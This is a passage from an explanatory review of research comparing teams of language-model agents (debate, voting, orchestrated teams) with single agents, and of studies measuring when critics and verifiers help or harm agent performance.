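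On MuSiQue, with both systems capped at 1,000 tokens, the single agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, wrote between 200 and 300 visible thinking tokens on average, and the sequential team wrote about twice as many. The single agent still did better, getting 124 questions right that the team got wrong, while the team got 72 right that the single agent got wrong. The team explored about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent missed. But the team also drifted from the question more often, and in 23 cases it wrote the right answer in its reasoning but left it out of its final reply.

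Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, tested models with their thinking mode switched on or off. With thinking off, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 61.7 per cent alone on GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K. A debate between two agents with opposing roles, decided by a judge, lowered the score to 48.4 per cent. When an agent instead criticised and revised the first solution, the score rose to 67.8 per cent.

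The teams improved accuracy less when thinking was turned on. Criticism and revision raised accuracy on a programming benchmark by 4.9 points without thinking, but lowered it by 4.3 points with thinking. The gain from an ordinary debate on school science questions shrank from 3.4 to 1.5 points. The teams lost most of their advantage even though they were allowed to use more tokens than the single call Li and colleagues compared them with.

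### When one model cannot use all the evidence

Tran and Kiela tested their prediction about agents that make poor use of their context by damaging the context given to Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue, with a cap of 1,000 thinking tokens. The single agent did better than the sequential team when they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, but the team was clearly better at 70 per cent. Masking tokens with a blank symbol produced a similar reversal.

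The single agent stayed ahead when the researchers damaged the text in other ways. Its lead was small after they deleted 70 per cent of the tokens, and it also did better when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics. A team may therefore help when misleading text would mislead a single chain of reasoning, but this kind of damage is artificial, and a long document with a few distractions may not have the same effect.

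In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose one of four candidates. The facts they all shared favoured a wrong candidate, while the facts divided among them favoured the right one. Debate got 18.2 per cent right, compared with 1.0 per cent for a vote over 30 answers that used almost the same number of tokens.

Yet random guessing would have got 25 per cent right. The vote did so badly because agents working alone tended to choose the candidate that the shared facts favoured. Debate led some of them to change their choice. The single call with all the facts in its prompt got 92.5 per cent right and used 777 tokens, compared with about 23,600 for the debate.

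### A result in favour of teams

Huang and colleagues found earlier that debate on GSM8K did no better than a vote among the same number of answers. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, objected that this test used only one size of debate and one fairly easy benchmark. They varied the number of agents and rounds and tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro.

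They also tested mixture-of-agents, a design with several layers. In the first layer, several copies of a model propose answers. In each later layer, the copies read all the previous layer's answers and write new ones. A final model call combines the last layer's answers. The prompts stay shorter than in a debate because they don't include the whole history.

A single chain of thought got 64.3 per cent of the answers right. Voting did best with 10 answers, scoring 68.7 per cent. Debate did best with four agents and two rounds, scoring 70.0 per cent, and mixture-of-agents did best with five proposers and four layers, scoring 71.4 per cent. These three setups had comparable estimated running times. Voting was the better choice when the budget was no more than about three times that of a single chain of thought.

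Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the lead for debate in particular could be chance. Wunderlich and colleagues also tried many more settings for debate and mixture-of-agents than for voting. The best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is, which favours those two methods. The researchers reply that the same pattern appeared across similar settings and on a second benchmark, which makes the result for mixture-of-agents harder to dismiss.

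They also compared teams of a small model with one larger model, which did better in this test. A single chain of thought from the 70B model got 64.3 per cent. No arrangement of Llama 3.1 8B reached 53 per cent, although the largest arrangements used more computation than that single chain.

### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results for 516 team configurations from nine studies. Five of the studies compared teams with both a single quick answer and a vote or similar combination of several answers. Teams beat the quick answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they did not beat the combined answers. Only 15 of those 53 wins over the quick answer had been clearly larger than chance. Teams beat both baselines in the other 70 comparisons, although some of the baselines may have used fewer tokens than the teams.

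Teams scored an average of 4.2 points lower than single models that gave several answers or had a matched budget. In 74 per cent of these comparisons, the team scored no higher than the single model. The average gap was 5.1 points when the single model gave several answers and 1.2 points when the studies matched a named resource. The 1.2-point figure comes from two studies, one of them by Tran and Kiela.

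The nine studies are not a random sample. Six are sceptical audits, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five without a search protocol. One study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. The nine also include the studies by Choi, by Tran and Kiela, and by Wunderlich, so the audit does not independently confirm their results. It cannot show how often teams help in general, but it does show how much the choice of baseline matters. For example, a team method by Ke and colleagues was 8.9 points ahead of the baselines in their own paper and 2.4 points behind in a later audit.

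### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they matched different quantities in their comparisons. Choi and colleagues matched the number of agents, Ferreira and colleagues the number of answers, and Tran and Kiela the cap on thinking. Wunderlich and colleagues matched estimated running time. With their formulas and hardware, the 70B model takes about 12 times as long to write a token as to read one, so the extra reading in a debate adds little to its running time but can account for most of its tokens. A debate that is efficient for someone who owns the hardware could therefore be expensive for someone who pays for every token.

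In tests by Wunderlich and colleagues, extra computation helped most on hard questions, judged by how often a single chain of thought solved them. With 15 to 20 times the computation, accuracy rose by 2.2 points on easy questions and by 9.0 points on hard ones, where it started at 8.4 per cent. These figures average over all methods, including voting, so they don't show whether communication between models also helps most on hard questions. There is still reason to expect debate to do relatively better on them, because a vote cannot help when the most common answer is wrong.

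Difficulty does not fully explain why results differ, since two studies used MMLU-Pro and reached opposite results for mixture-of-agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found it 7.2 points behind a vote at equal token cost, using an 8B model and two layers, while Wunderlich and colleagues found it 2.7 points ahead, using a 70B model and four layers. The larger model may be better at combining answers, but the studies also differ in design and in how they measure cost, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of model strength.

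### How far the results apply to newer models

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Ferreira and colleagues included some recent models, such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, but only in small versions. They chose small models because a frontier model makes too few mistakes on these benchmarks for an improvement from debate to be visible. For the same reason, debate is unlikely to be worth the extra computation on such questions with a newer model.

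Harder questions leave more room for improvement, but the evidence on stronger models is mixed. Tran and Kiela ran several generations of Gemini on MuSiQue without a cap on thinking. Both the single agent and the sequential team improved with newer models, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead. But the sequential design was the weakest of their five designs at large budgets, and this comparison did not include debate. The higher scores for debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro leave open the possibility that a strong model can make better use of another agent's criticism.

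A test on a current model would need to compare debate both with longer thinking and with a vote over several long chains of thought. Ferreira and colleagues found that such a vote was the most effective use of computation in their experiments. Tran and Kiela's single agent had only one chain, and Wunderlich and colleagues took their votes from a model without a thinking mode, so neither study compared debate with this method.

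## Teams and single agents on long tasks with tools

Repairing a large program or analysing a company's accounts can take an agent dozens of steps, such as searching, reading files and running commands. Each result affects what the agent does next, so an early mistake can spoil all the later work. An agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and never recovers from a mistake will complete a 50-step task only 36 per cent of the time.

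Voting is harder on long tasks with tools, because two good repairs of the same program may share almost no lines of code. Dividing the work can also lose information. An agent that hands over a task usually passes on a summary, and the next agent doesn't have the details left out of it. A single agent keeps the full history for as long as it fits in the context.

### Five designs on six benchmarks

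*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which researchers at Google and MIT released in December 2025, compares one agent with four kinds of team on tasks of this sort. The first version covered 180 configurations, each a combination of a model, a design and a benchmark. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, later published an extended version with 260. The strongest of the nine models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team designs were:

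- **Independent:** three agents work alone, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate over three rounds.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator directs three agents and checks their work, over up to five rounds.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message one another.

All five designs had the same tools, task prompts and limit on total steps. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calls this only an approximate match in computation. The single agent took 7 turns on average, while the teams took 11 to 44.

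The table gives average success rates over all models, with the change relative to the single agent in brackets.

| Benchmark | Single agent (%) | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | Centralised (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | Decentralised (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | Decentralised (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
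| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | Independent (+1.7%) | Centralised (−19.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2 | Hybrid (−2.1%) | Independent (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8 | Hybrid (−39.1%) | Independent (−70.0%) |

The 80.8 per cent gain is relative, a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent of tasks. The average change across all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3 per cent.

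Records of the runs suggest why the results differed so much. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulation and news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent worked through the same sources in turn and covered them less thoroughly. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, and only the third agent's work was necessary.

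In January 2026, a Google article on *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* concluded that teams do much better on tasks with parallel parts and worse on sequential ones. The two extreme benchmarks fit this conclusion, but there are only two of them. Kim and colleagues also describe the software repairs as divisible, yet no team design beat the single agent on them. Their complexity score for each task doesn't settle the matter, because they based it partly on how much performance teams had lost on that task's benchmark.

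### What error amplification measures

In the study, error amplification was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams, compared with 1 for a single agent. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower figure for centralised teams to the orchestrator, which can catch mistakes before they reach the final answer.

These figures estimate, from the tokens in the records, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often. A second measure, the team's share of failed tasks divided by the single agent's, is only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, single agents succeeded on 46.6 per cent of tasks, independent teams on 37.0 per cent and centralised teams on 46.3 per cent, so independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as single agents, and centralised teams failed about as often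 as single agents. Teams with a checking orchestrator did better than teams without checking, but on average they did no better than a single agent.

The poor result for independent agents also says little about voting. Their aggregator didn't look for a majority or choose the best output.

### How firm the 45 per cent threshold is

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a configuration's success from the model's capability, the task and the design. In cross-validation, it explained about 37 per cent of the variance in success among configurations left out of the fitting. A much simpler version with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36 per cent, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little.

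Error amplification had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.66), but its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant, even after a correction for the grouping of results by benchmark. However, the regression uses one error-amplification value per design for all six benchmarks. With so few distinct values, the effect of error amplification is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between the designs.

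The regression also produced the claim that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. If b is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average, the estimated effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236b.

This reaches zero at b = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 per cent. However, the 95 per cent interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold is very uncertain. The second number is significant in the ordinary analysis (p = 0.004) but not after correcting for grouping (p = 0.105). The single agent's success rate remains a significant predictor by itself, which shows that teams also tend to succeed where single agents do, but not that the benefit of a team shrinks.

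In a further check on 16 pairs of a model and a benchmark, using SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15. The comparison favoured teams, because it set the single agent against the best of four team designs on only 20 tasks. The best team won in all nine pairs where the single agent scored below 45 per cent, but in three of them by only one task. The centralised design beat the single agent in only five of the nine.

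Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out another problem with plotting a team's gain against the single agent's score. If the single agent does badly by chance, the team's apparent gain rises, so chance alone can produce a pattern in which weak agents gain and strong ones lose. In the journal version of their paper, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

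### Fresh attempts as an alternative

Kim and colleagues did not test whether a single agent would do better by starting over several times. Dong and Shigida (2026) tested something close to this in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, using 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. They allowed two dollars per problem and compared three ways of spending it: repeated single calls to a model, one long run by an agent that could write and test code in a terminal, and three separate agent runs with a third of the budget each. A problem counted as solved if an automatic judge accepted any of the attempts.

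The repeated calls solved more problems than either agent method at any given cost, for every model and level of difficulty. They also solved more with the same number of calls. Dong and Shigida compare methods by −ln(1 − p)/c, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and c is its cost; a higher value is better. Suppose a call succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and an agent run costs four times as much and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The values are 0.36 for the call and 0.23 for the agent. Four calls would cost the same as one agent run and have a 76 per cent chance of producing at least one correct program.

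Long runs were expensive partly because an agent rereads a growing history at each step. On one closely studied problem, cost rose almost quadratically with the number of calls. Some agents also kept making small changes to an approach that could not work, whereas a new attempt could begin with a different idea.

This result depends on having a judge that can recognise a correct answer. The problems were self-contained, unlike repairs to a large program, where an agent has to explore the files before it can propose a fix. The experiment provides a demanding baseline for any team that has such a judge, but it doesn't test teamwork, because the agents never communicated.

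### Results with newer models

Tests on newer models support the threshold better for strong single agents than for weak ones. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on web research. The single agents scored 45, 36 and 34 per cent, and the best teams scored 48, 50 and 48 per cent. These gains fit the rule, but the regression was worse at predicting the best design than it had been on the original data, where it was right for 87 per cent of held-out configurations. For all three newer models it predicted the hybrid design, which was never the best.

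Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service, using a preregistered plan. In each task, an agent talks to a customer, played by another model, and handles the request under a company's written policy. Their team had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, a database agent with sole access to the tools, and a policy adviser. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation contains.

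Thirteen combinations of a model and a type of service passed the technical checks. In ten, the single agent scored clearly above 45 per cent, and the team did worse every time, by 11 to 81 percentage points. In two, the single agent scored clearly below that threshold, where the rule predicts a gain from using a team. The team did worse there too, scoring 19.3 per cent against the single agent's 32.7 in one and 12.0 against 34.0 in the other. In the last combination, the single agent scored close to the threshold and the team tied with it. When the researchers changed the model that played the customer, the team did 10 points better than the single agent in that combination.

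Conversations in which the team ran out of tokens accounted for about three quarters of its average loss. Without the token limit, the team still did worse than the single agent in one of the two combinations below the threshold. In the other, it matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens.

The hand-over from the orchestrator to the database agent also worked badly, although Yang and Shi did not measure how much of the loss this caused. The orchestrator had no description of the tools. Of its orders to change something, the database agent carried out only 25 per cent exactly as written, and another 13 per cent named a tool that didn't exist. In a small trial where the orchestrator could see the tool descriptions, the database agent carried out 72 per cent of such orders exactly as written, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with this change. Their results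 are therefore weak evidence against a better-designed team.

They also gave one agent the team's routine of planning and reviewing, with the same token limit. This agent scored 36.0 per cent in the combination where the team scored 12.0. The team's loss therefore came from dividing the work, from the missing tool descriptions, or from both, rather than from the routine itself. Dividing the work also did not make the system noticeably safer. 43 of the team's 1,950 conversations failed with a change to the records that should not have happened, compared with 55 of the single agent's, a difference that could be due to chance.

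Large gains from adding agents do appear on much bigger tasks. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol agents to rebuild five large programs from scratch in six hours. Each agent chose its own part of the work, tested it and merged it into a shared codebase. The rebuilt programs passed an average of 19.3 per cent of tests with one agent, 20.7 with eight, 26.5 with 32 and 28.8 with 128. For the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.9 per cent with one agent to 55.1 with 1,024.

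All the systems had the same time limit, but the larger ones could use far more computation. The results show that a team can get more done by a deadline, but not that it uses tokens more efficiently or that separate attempts would have done worse.

The low starting score in *Agensh* is consistent with the 45 per cent rule. As models improve, they will pass the threshold on more of today's benchmarks, and any remaining advantage for teams should be found on harder and larger tasks. But the customer service example shows that a low score is not enough to predict a gain, because the task must also be suitable for dividing among agents.

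### Which tasks suit a team

A team is most clearly useful when agents can finish parts of a task separately and then combine them. In one of the *Agensh* runs, agents agreed on how the modules of a program would connect and then wrote them independently. But when Stanford researchers had two coding agents share work closely, the best agents lost nearly half their capability, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*. Splitting a job into files is therefore not enough if each agent's choices keep affecting the other's work.

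Wide searches can also suit a team. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) argues that several agents, each with its own context window, can follow different leads in parallel without filling one agent's context. The same advantage applies when there is more material than one model can use well, as in Tran and Kiela's tests with heavily damaged text. This is a reason to divide the reading, but it may not justify long discussions afterwards. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), ordinary teams gained little or got worse as they grew, which the researchers attribute to agents reading an unlimited number of messages. Their own design, which uses citations by other agents to help pick out useful messages, kept improving up to 128 agents.

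Tasks are poorly suited to a team when each step depends on the last, when all the relevant information is available from the start, or when a customer reveals it too gradually for anyone to divide the work in advance. The same is true of short tasks that depend on one difficult idea. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) added a manager and an auditor to the agent doing the work. This helped most when the difficulty was carrying out a long job reliably. Performance on several kinds of short analytical task improved less or got worse.

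Kim and colleagues also treat a large number of tools as a disadvantage for teams, but the evidence for this is weaker. The effect is no longer statistically significant after the correction for grouping, and a decentralised team slightly outperformed a single agent on WorkBench, which had the most tools of the six benchmarks.

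## Experiments that isolate the critic

A team may outperform a single model because of its critic, extra attempts or tools. To measure the critic's contribution, researchers can keep the agent and tasks the same and change only which critic reviews the work, when it does so and how it was trained.

### Models reviewing their own work

A model can criticise its own work, which avoids the need for a second model. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models became less accurate when they tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. This may be because they lack the knowledge to recognise a mistake, or because they have the knowledge but don't use it.

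Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same mistake in two different places. In one version, a user's message asks for the sum of 1 and 1 and gives the wrong answer, 3. In the other, the wrong answer is already in the model's own reply, and the model continues writing from there. Tsui calls the relative loss of accuracy the model's blind spot:

1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the mistake in the user's message).

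A model has a blind spot of 64.5 per cent if, for example, it reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time when the mistake is in the user's message and 28.4 per cent of the time when the mistake is in its own reply. This was the average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training, which missed in their own replies roughly two thirds of the mistakes they could correct in someone else's message. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent.

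Tsui had inserted these mistakes. For mistakes the models had made themselves, the test gives only a lower bound. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes as if a user had written them, the models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent. This range is more relevant to anyone considering sending a model's answer to a second copy of the same model, and it suggests a much smaller benefit.

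The blind spot also depends on training. Reasoning models had almost none, and some did slightly better with mistakes in their own replies. Tsui attributes this to their training examples, which often contain phrases such as "wait" or "hold on" followed by a correction. Most ordinary instruction data contains no such phrases. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot of the non-reasoning models by 89.3 per cent, without a second agent. However, every item in the benchmark contains a mistake, so the test doesn't show whether adding "Wait" after a right answer would lead a model to abandon it.

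Mistakes in proofs are harder to spot than arithmetic errors. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours marking the solutions' 1,860 steps, and counted a step as wrong if it lacked justification or rested on an earlier mistake. Language models then marked the same steps.

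The weaker verifiers passed nearly everything. The published scores average the share of sound steps accepted and the share of faulty steps caught, and both rates can be worked out from them. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 97 per cent of sound steps but caught only about 44 per cent of faulty ones. GPT-4.1 accepted 98 per cent of sound steps and caught 14 per cent of faulty ones. In one case, Gemini proved a claim at a single point and then treated it as general, and a fairly strong open model accepted the step without comment.

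Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93 per cent of the sound steps in its own proofs and 85 per cent of those in GPT-5's. It was also worst at catching mistakes in its own proofs. Both results could reflect a bias towards its own work, but GPT-5 also caught the fewest mistakes in Gemini's proofs, so those mistakes may have been harder to find.

All three models were better at marking steps than at writing correct ones, which is encouraging for teams with verifiers. Longer thinking also improved the marking. But when Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote among 4 to 16 quick verdicts from one small model, the vote was hardly better than a single verdict, so a panel of identical critics may add little.

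These scores do not show how much worse a team that writes and revises proofs would do without its verifier. To measure that, researchers would have to remove the verifier, allow the same number of attempts and compare the final proofs. Pandit and colleagues did not return the verdicts to the proof writers for revision. Sharif and Rehman used a validator that triggered revisions, but they did not match the number of attempts.

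### A second model as reviewer

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to the study's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the texts and planted five errors in each, such as a false fact, an inconsistency or a missing function. The study ran ten kinds of review three times on every text, for a total of 900 sessions.

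The table shows six of the ten. F1 combines the other two columns into one score, which is high only if both are high.

| Reviewer | Findings that matched a planted error (%) | Planted errors found (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude, same session, second pass | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| Claude, new session | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 |
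| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |

Reviewing in a new session instead of the session that produced the text raised F1 by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. The new session also did not include the original request, which was a second difference between the two reviews. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, but its lead over Claude in a new session was not statistically significant either. Only the second pass in the same session was significantly worse than the new session.

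Pairs of reviews gave a clearer result. In the first run, Claude in a new session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so the pair found 85 in total, or 56.7 per cent. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions together found 64, or 42.7 per cent. The difference is 14 percentage points (95 per cent interval 6.7 to 22.0).

This could mean that a different model finds different errors, or just that GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer. Comparing the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4 helps distinguish these explanations. On the 29 texts where all the sessions worked, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. That difference is not significant, so the study does not show that mixing models is better than using the strongest reviewer twice.

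Several weaknesses affect the comparison with Claude:

- **Records:** Claude's sessions have no raw output, only summaries that another Claude session copied into files. Song excluded one run because 92 per cent of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. The remaining records are unverified.
- **Language:** In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, while most of the others were in Korean. The program that matched findings to errors looked for Korean keywords, so it may have given Claude too little credit.
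- **Variation:** Claude's three runs in new sessions found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across different combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7 to 56.7 per cent of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0 to 42.7. Both headline figures are the highest in their range.
- **Cost:** The pairs used the same number of reviews, but not necessarily the same number of tokens.

The best reviewer also varied with the kind of text. On code, Claude in a new session had an F1 of 40.7 per cent, against 29.8 for GPT-5.4. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 40.7 and Claude 24.5. Song did not test these differences for significance, but on the tutorials all six conditions with an outside model beat all four with Claude.

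### False alarms

About seven in ten findings in Song's study matched no planted error. Some may have been real defects. Others were mistakes by the reviewer, and an automatic keyword search found 136 cases in which an outside model appeared to report that a real tool or feature did not exist.

False alarms matter more when most answers are right. Suppose a critic catches 70 per cent of wrong answers and also flags 10 per cent of right ones.

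| Of 1,000 answers | 20% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 140 of 200 | 35 of 50 |
| Right answers flagged | 80 of 800 | 95 of 950 |
| All flags | 220 | 130 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 64% | 27% |

The critic is equally good in both columns, but nearly three quarters of its flags in the second are false. An agent that learned to trust the critic on hard tasks would trust it too much on easy ones.

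The harm depends on how the agent responds to a flag. Suppose that, among the answers the critic flags, the agent corrects half of the wrong ones and spoils a quarter of the right ones. When 20 per cent of all answers are wrong, it corrects 70 and spoils 20. When 5 per cent are wrong, it corrects about 18 and spoils about 24, so the team would do better without the critic.

### An accurate critic that lowers success

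Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that a critic can predict failure accurately and still make an agent fail more often. They trained a small model to monitor an agent and estimate the probability that its run would fail. If the estimate exceeded 60 per cent, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again or added a warning to the agent's context. The system could intervene up to three times per run.

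The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen in training. AUROC is the probability that the critic gives a higher failure score to a randomly chosen example from a failed run than to one from a successful run. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect critic would score 1. The researchers then tested the critic with three agents on three sets of tasks. The table shows percentage success rates without the critic and with the best of four versions of the intervention.

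| Tasks | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that combine facts) | 57.0 → 54.7 | 70.3 → 70.3 | 64.0 → 38.5 |
| GAIA (research with tools) | 18.9 → 14.5 | 34.4 → 31.1 | 46.7 → 16.7 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 5.8 → 8.6 | 14.7 → 15.8 | 16.1 → 16.6 |

On HotPotQA, the same critic had no effect on GLM's success rate in its best version but lowered MiniMax's by about 26 points. Almost all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was already about to answer correctly. A single intervention often led the agent to drop its answer and start an unnecessary search, which triggered more interventions.

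Changing when the critic intervened did not solve the problem. With Qwen on HotPotQA, Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds for intervening, and the success rate stayed below 57 per cent at every one. Intervening at random, as often as the critic did, gave 49 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the critic at its usual threshold. A critic with 14 billion parameters was no better at predicting failure than one with 0.6 billion.

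The content of the message mattered too, but a more specific message did not always help. When the agent model wrote a specific explanation to replace the standard warning, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7 to 54.0 per cent, still below its rate with no critic, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7 to 24.7 per cent.

One likely reason for the paradox is that the critic learned from the outcomes of whole runs. It could detect that a run was likely to fail without identifying which action was at fault, and undoing a sensible action does not help a run that is failing for another reason.

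Vasudev and colleagues also calculated what a perfect critic could achieve if it intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail. Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA would rise from 57.0 to 64.7 per cent. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would raise it to 68.0 per cent. Both figures assume perfect judgement. The second method requires two complete runs per task, but it cannot disrupt a run that is going well.

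### Testing a critic before using it

Because the effect varies so much between agents, Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial on about 50 tasks, run with and without the critic. In their trial with Qwen on ALFWorld, the critic's interventions recovered 12 per cent of the failures and disrupted 56 per cent of the successes. By the inequality for when a step helps, the threshold is

0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) = 0.82,

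so the critic should help only if the agent fails on more than 82 per cent of tasks. It failed on 89 per cent. The expected gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points.

On all 202 tasks, the best version of the intervention raised success by 2.8 points (p = 0.014). The true gain is probably somewhat smaller, because choosing the best of several versions inflates the estimate.

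The inequality must hold on the trial tasks because it only restates the numbers of recoveries and disruptions. Its practical use depends on whether the recovery and disruption rates carry over to later tasks, which the researchers checked only within ALFWorld. Their estimate of the disruption rate also rests on few cases, since an agent that succeeds on 11 per cent of 50 tasks has only five or six successes to lose. A trial gives a better estimate of that rate when the agent already succeeds often, which is also when disruption does the most damage.

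### After the plan or after the work

A critic can review a plan before any work begins or check the result at the end. *HEUREKABENCH* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) compared the two using an agent that analyses biological data. The agent answered 50 open-ended questions based on published studies, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the studies' findings. The scores below are averages over three runs.

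| Model | No critic | Critic after the plan | Critic at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.08 | 1.92 | 2.40 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 1.85 | 1.56 | 1.73 |

Reviewing the plan lowered the score for both models, while reviewing the result helped GPT-OSS but not Qwen. A critic that reviews the result can examine the agent's findings and request a missing analysis, but a critic that reviews the plan has to predict which steps will cause problems.

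Panigrahi and colleagues also report that the critic at the end mostly helped weak answers. With GPT-OSS, the 30 lowest-scoring answers rose from 1.32 to 1.91 on average. With Qwen, weak answers improved and strong ones got worse. However, the researchers sorted the questions by their scores in a single run without a critic, so chance could account for part of this pattern. They could have measured how much by running the agent twice without a critic. Yang and Shi warned of the same problem in comparisons of teams with single agents.

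The critic at the end also sent the agent back to do more analysis. The comparison therefore shows that the extra analysis prompted by the critic helped GPT-OSS, but not that it helped more than a second independent attempt would have.

### Critics trained on labelled errors

A general-purpose model told to find faults may find too many. In 2024, OpenAI instead trained a critic, CriticGPT, partly on code with deliberately inserted bugs, so the trainers knew which faults a good critique should mention.

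Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, trained critics for customer-service agents. A group of larger models labelled each action in 2,500 practice runs as valid or faulty and gave reasons. These models could sometimes consult a record of the correct actions. Two small critics, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned from the labels and then judged new actions without such a record. If a critic rejected an action, the agent could revise it before carrying it out.

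The researchers kept the same agent, Qwen3-32B, and changed only the critic. The table gives averages over four kinds of service.

| Critic | Success in one run (%) | Success in all of four runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 22.8 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 24.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 17.9 | 6.3 |
| Trained, 4 billion parameters | 31.8 | 15.9 |
| Trained, 8 billion parameters | 30.4 | 19.5 |

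All three prompted critics made the agent worse, although they were much larger than the trained ones. The trained critics hardly changed the success rate of a single run, but they made success more repeatable, which is an improvement in what Rabanser and colleagues call consistency.

False alarms explain much of the difference. Going by the shares that Saeidi and colleagues report, GPT-4.1 flagged about two thirds of the valid actions it judged. The two trained critics flagged about 18 and 15 per cent of valid actions, and caught a similar share of faulty ones to GPT-4.1. The agent kept revising valid actions after GPT-4.1 objected to them, which made the conversations longer.

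The critic did not help every agent. Saeidi and colleagues also trained small agents on successful runs that included the critic's comments. Averaged over the four kinds of service, adding the critic raised the share of tasks that the 8-billion-parameter agent completed in all four runs from 15.5 to about 19.5 per cent, but lowered the 4-billion-parameter agent's share from 18.8 to 14.1 per cent. Two of the services had only 18 and 20 tasks, so a few conversations could change these averages noticeably.

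### Calling the critic only when needed

Another way to reduce disruption is to call the critic only when the agent is uncertain. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (Park, Im and Kwon, 2026) tests this on ALFWorld, where the agent chooses each action from a list. The system converts the model's scores for these actions into probabilities. It calls the critic if the probability is spread over many actions or if the top two are almost equally likely. The critic is the same model with a different prompt. It proposes an action, which the system carries out.

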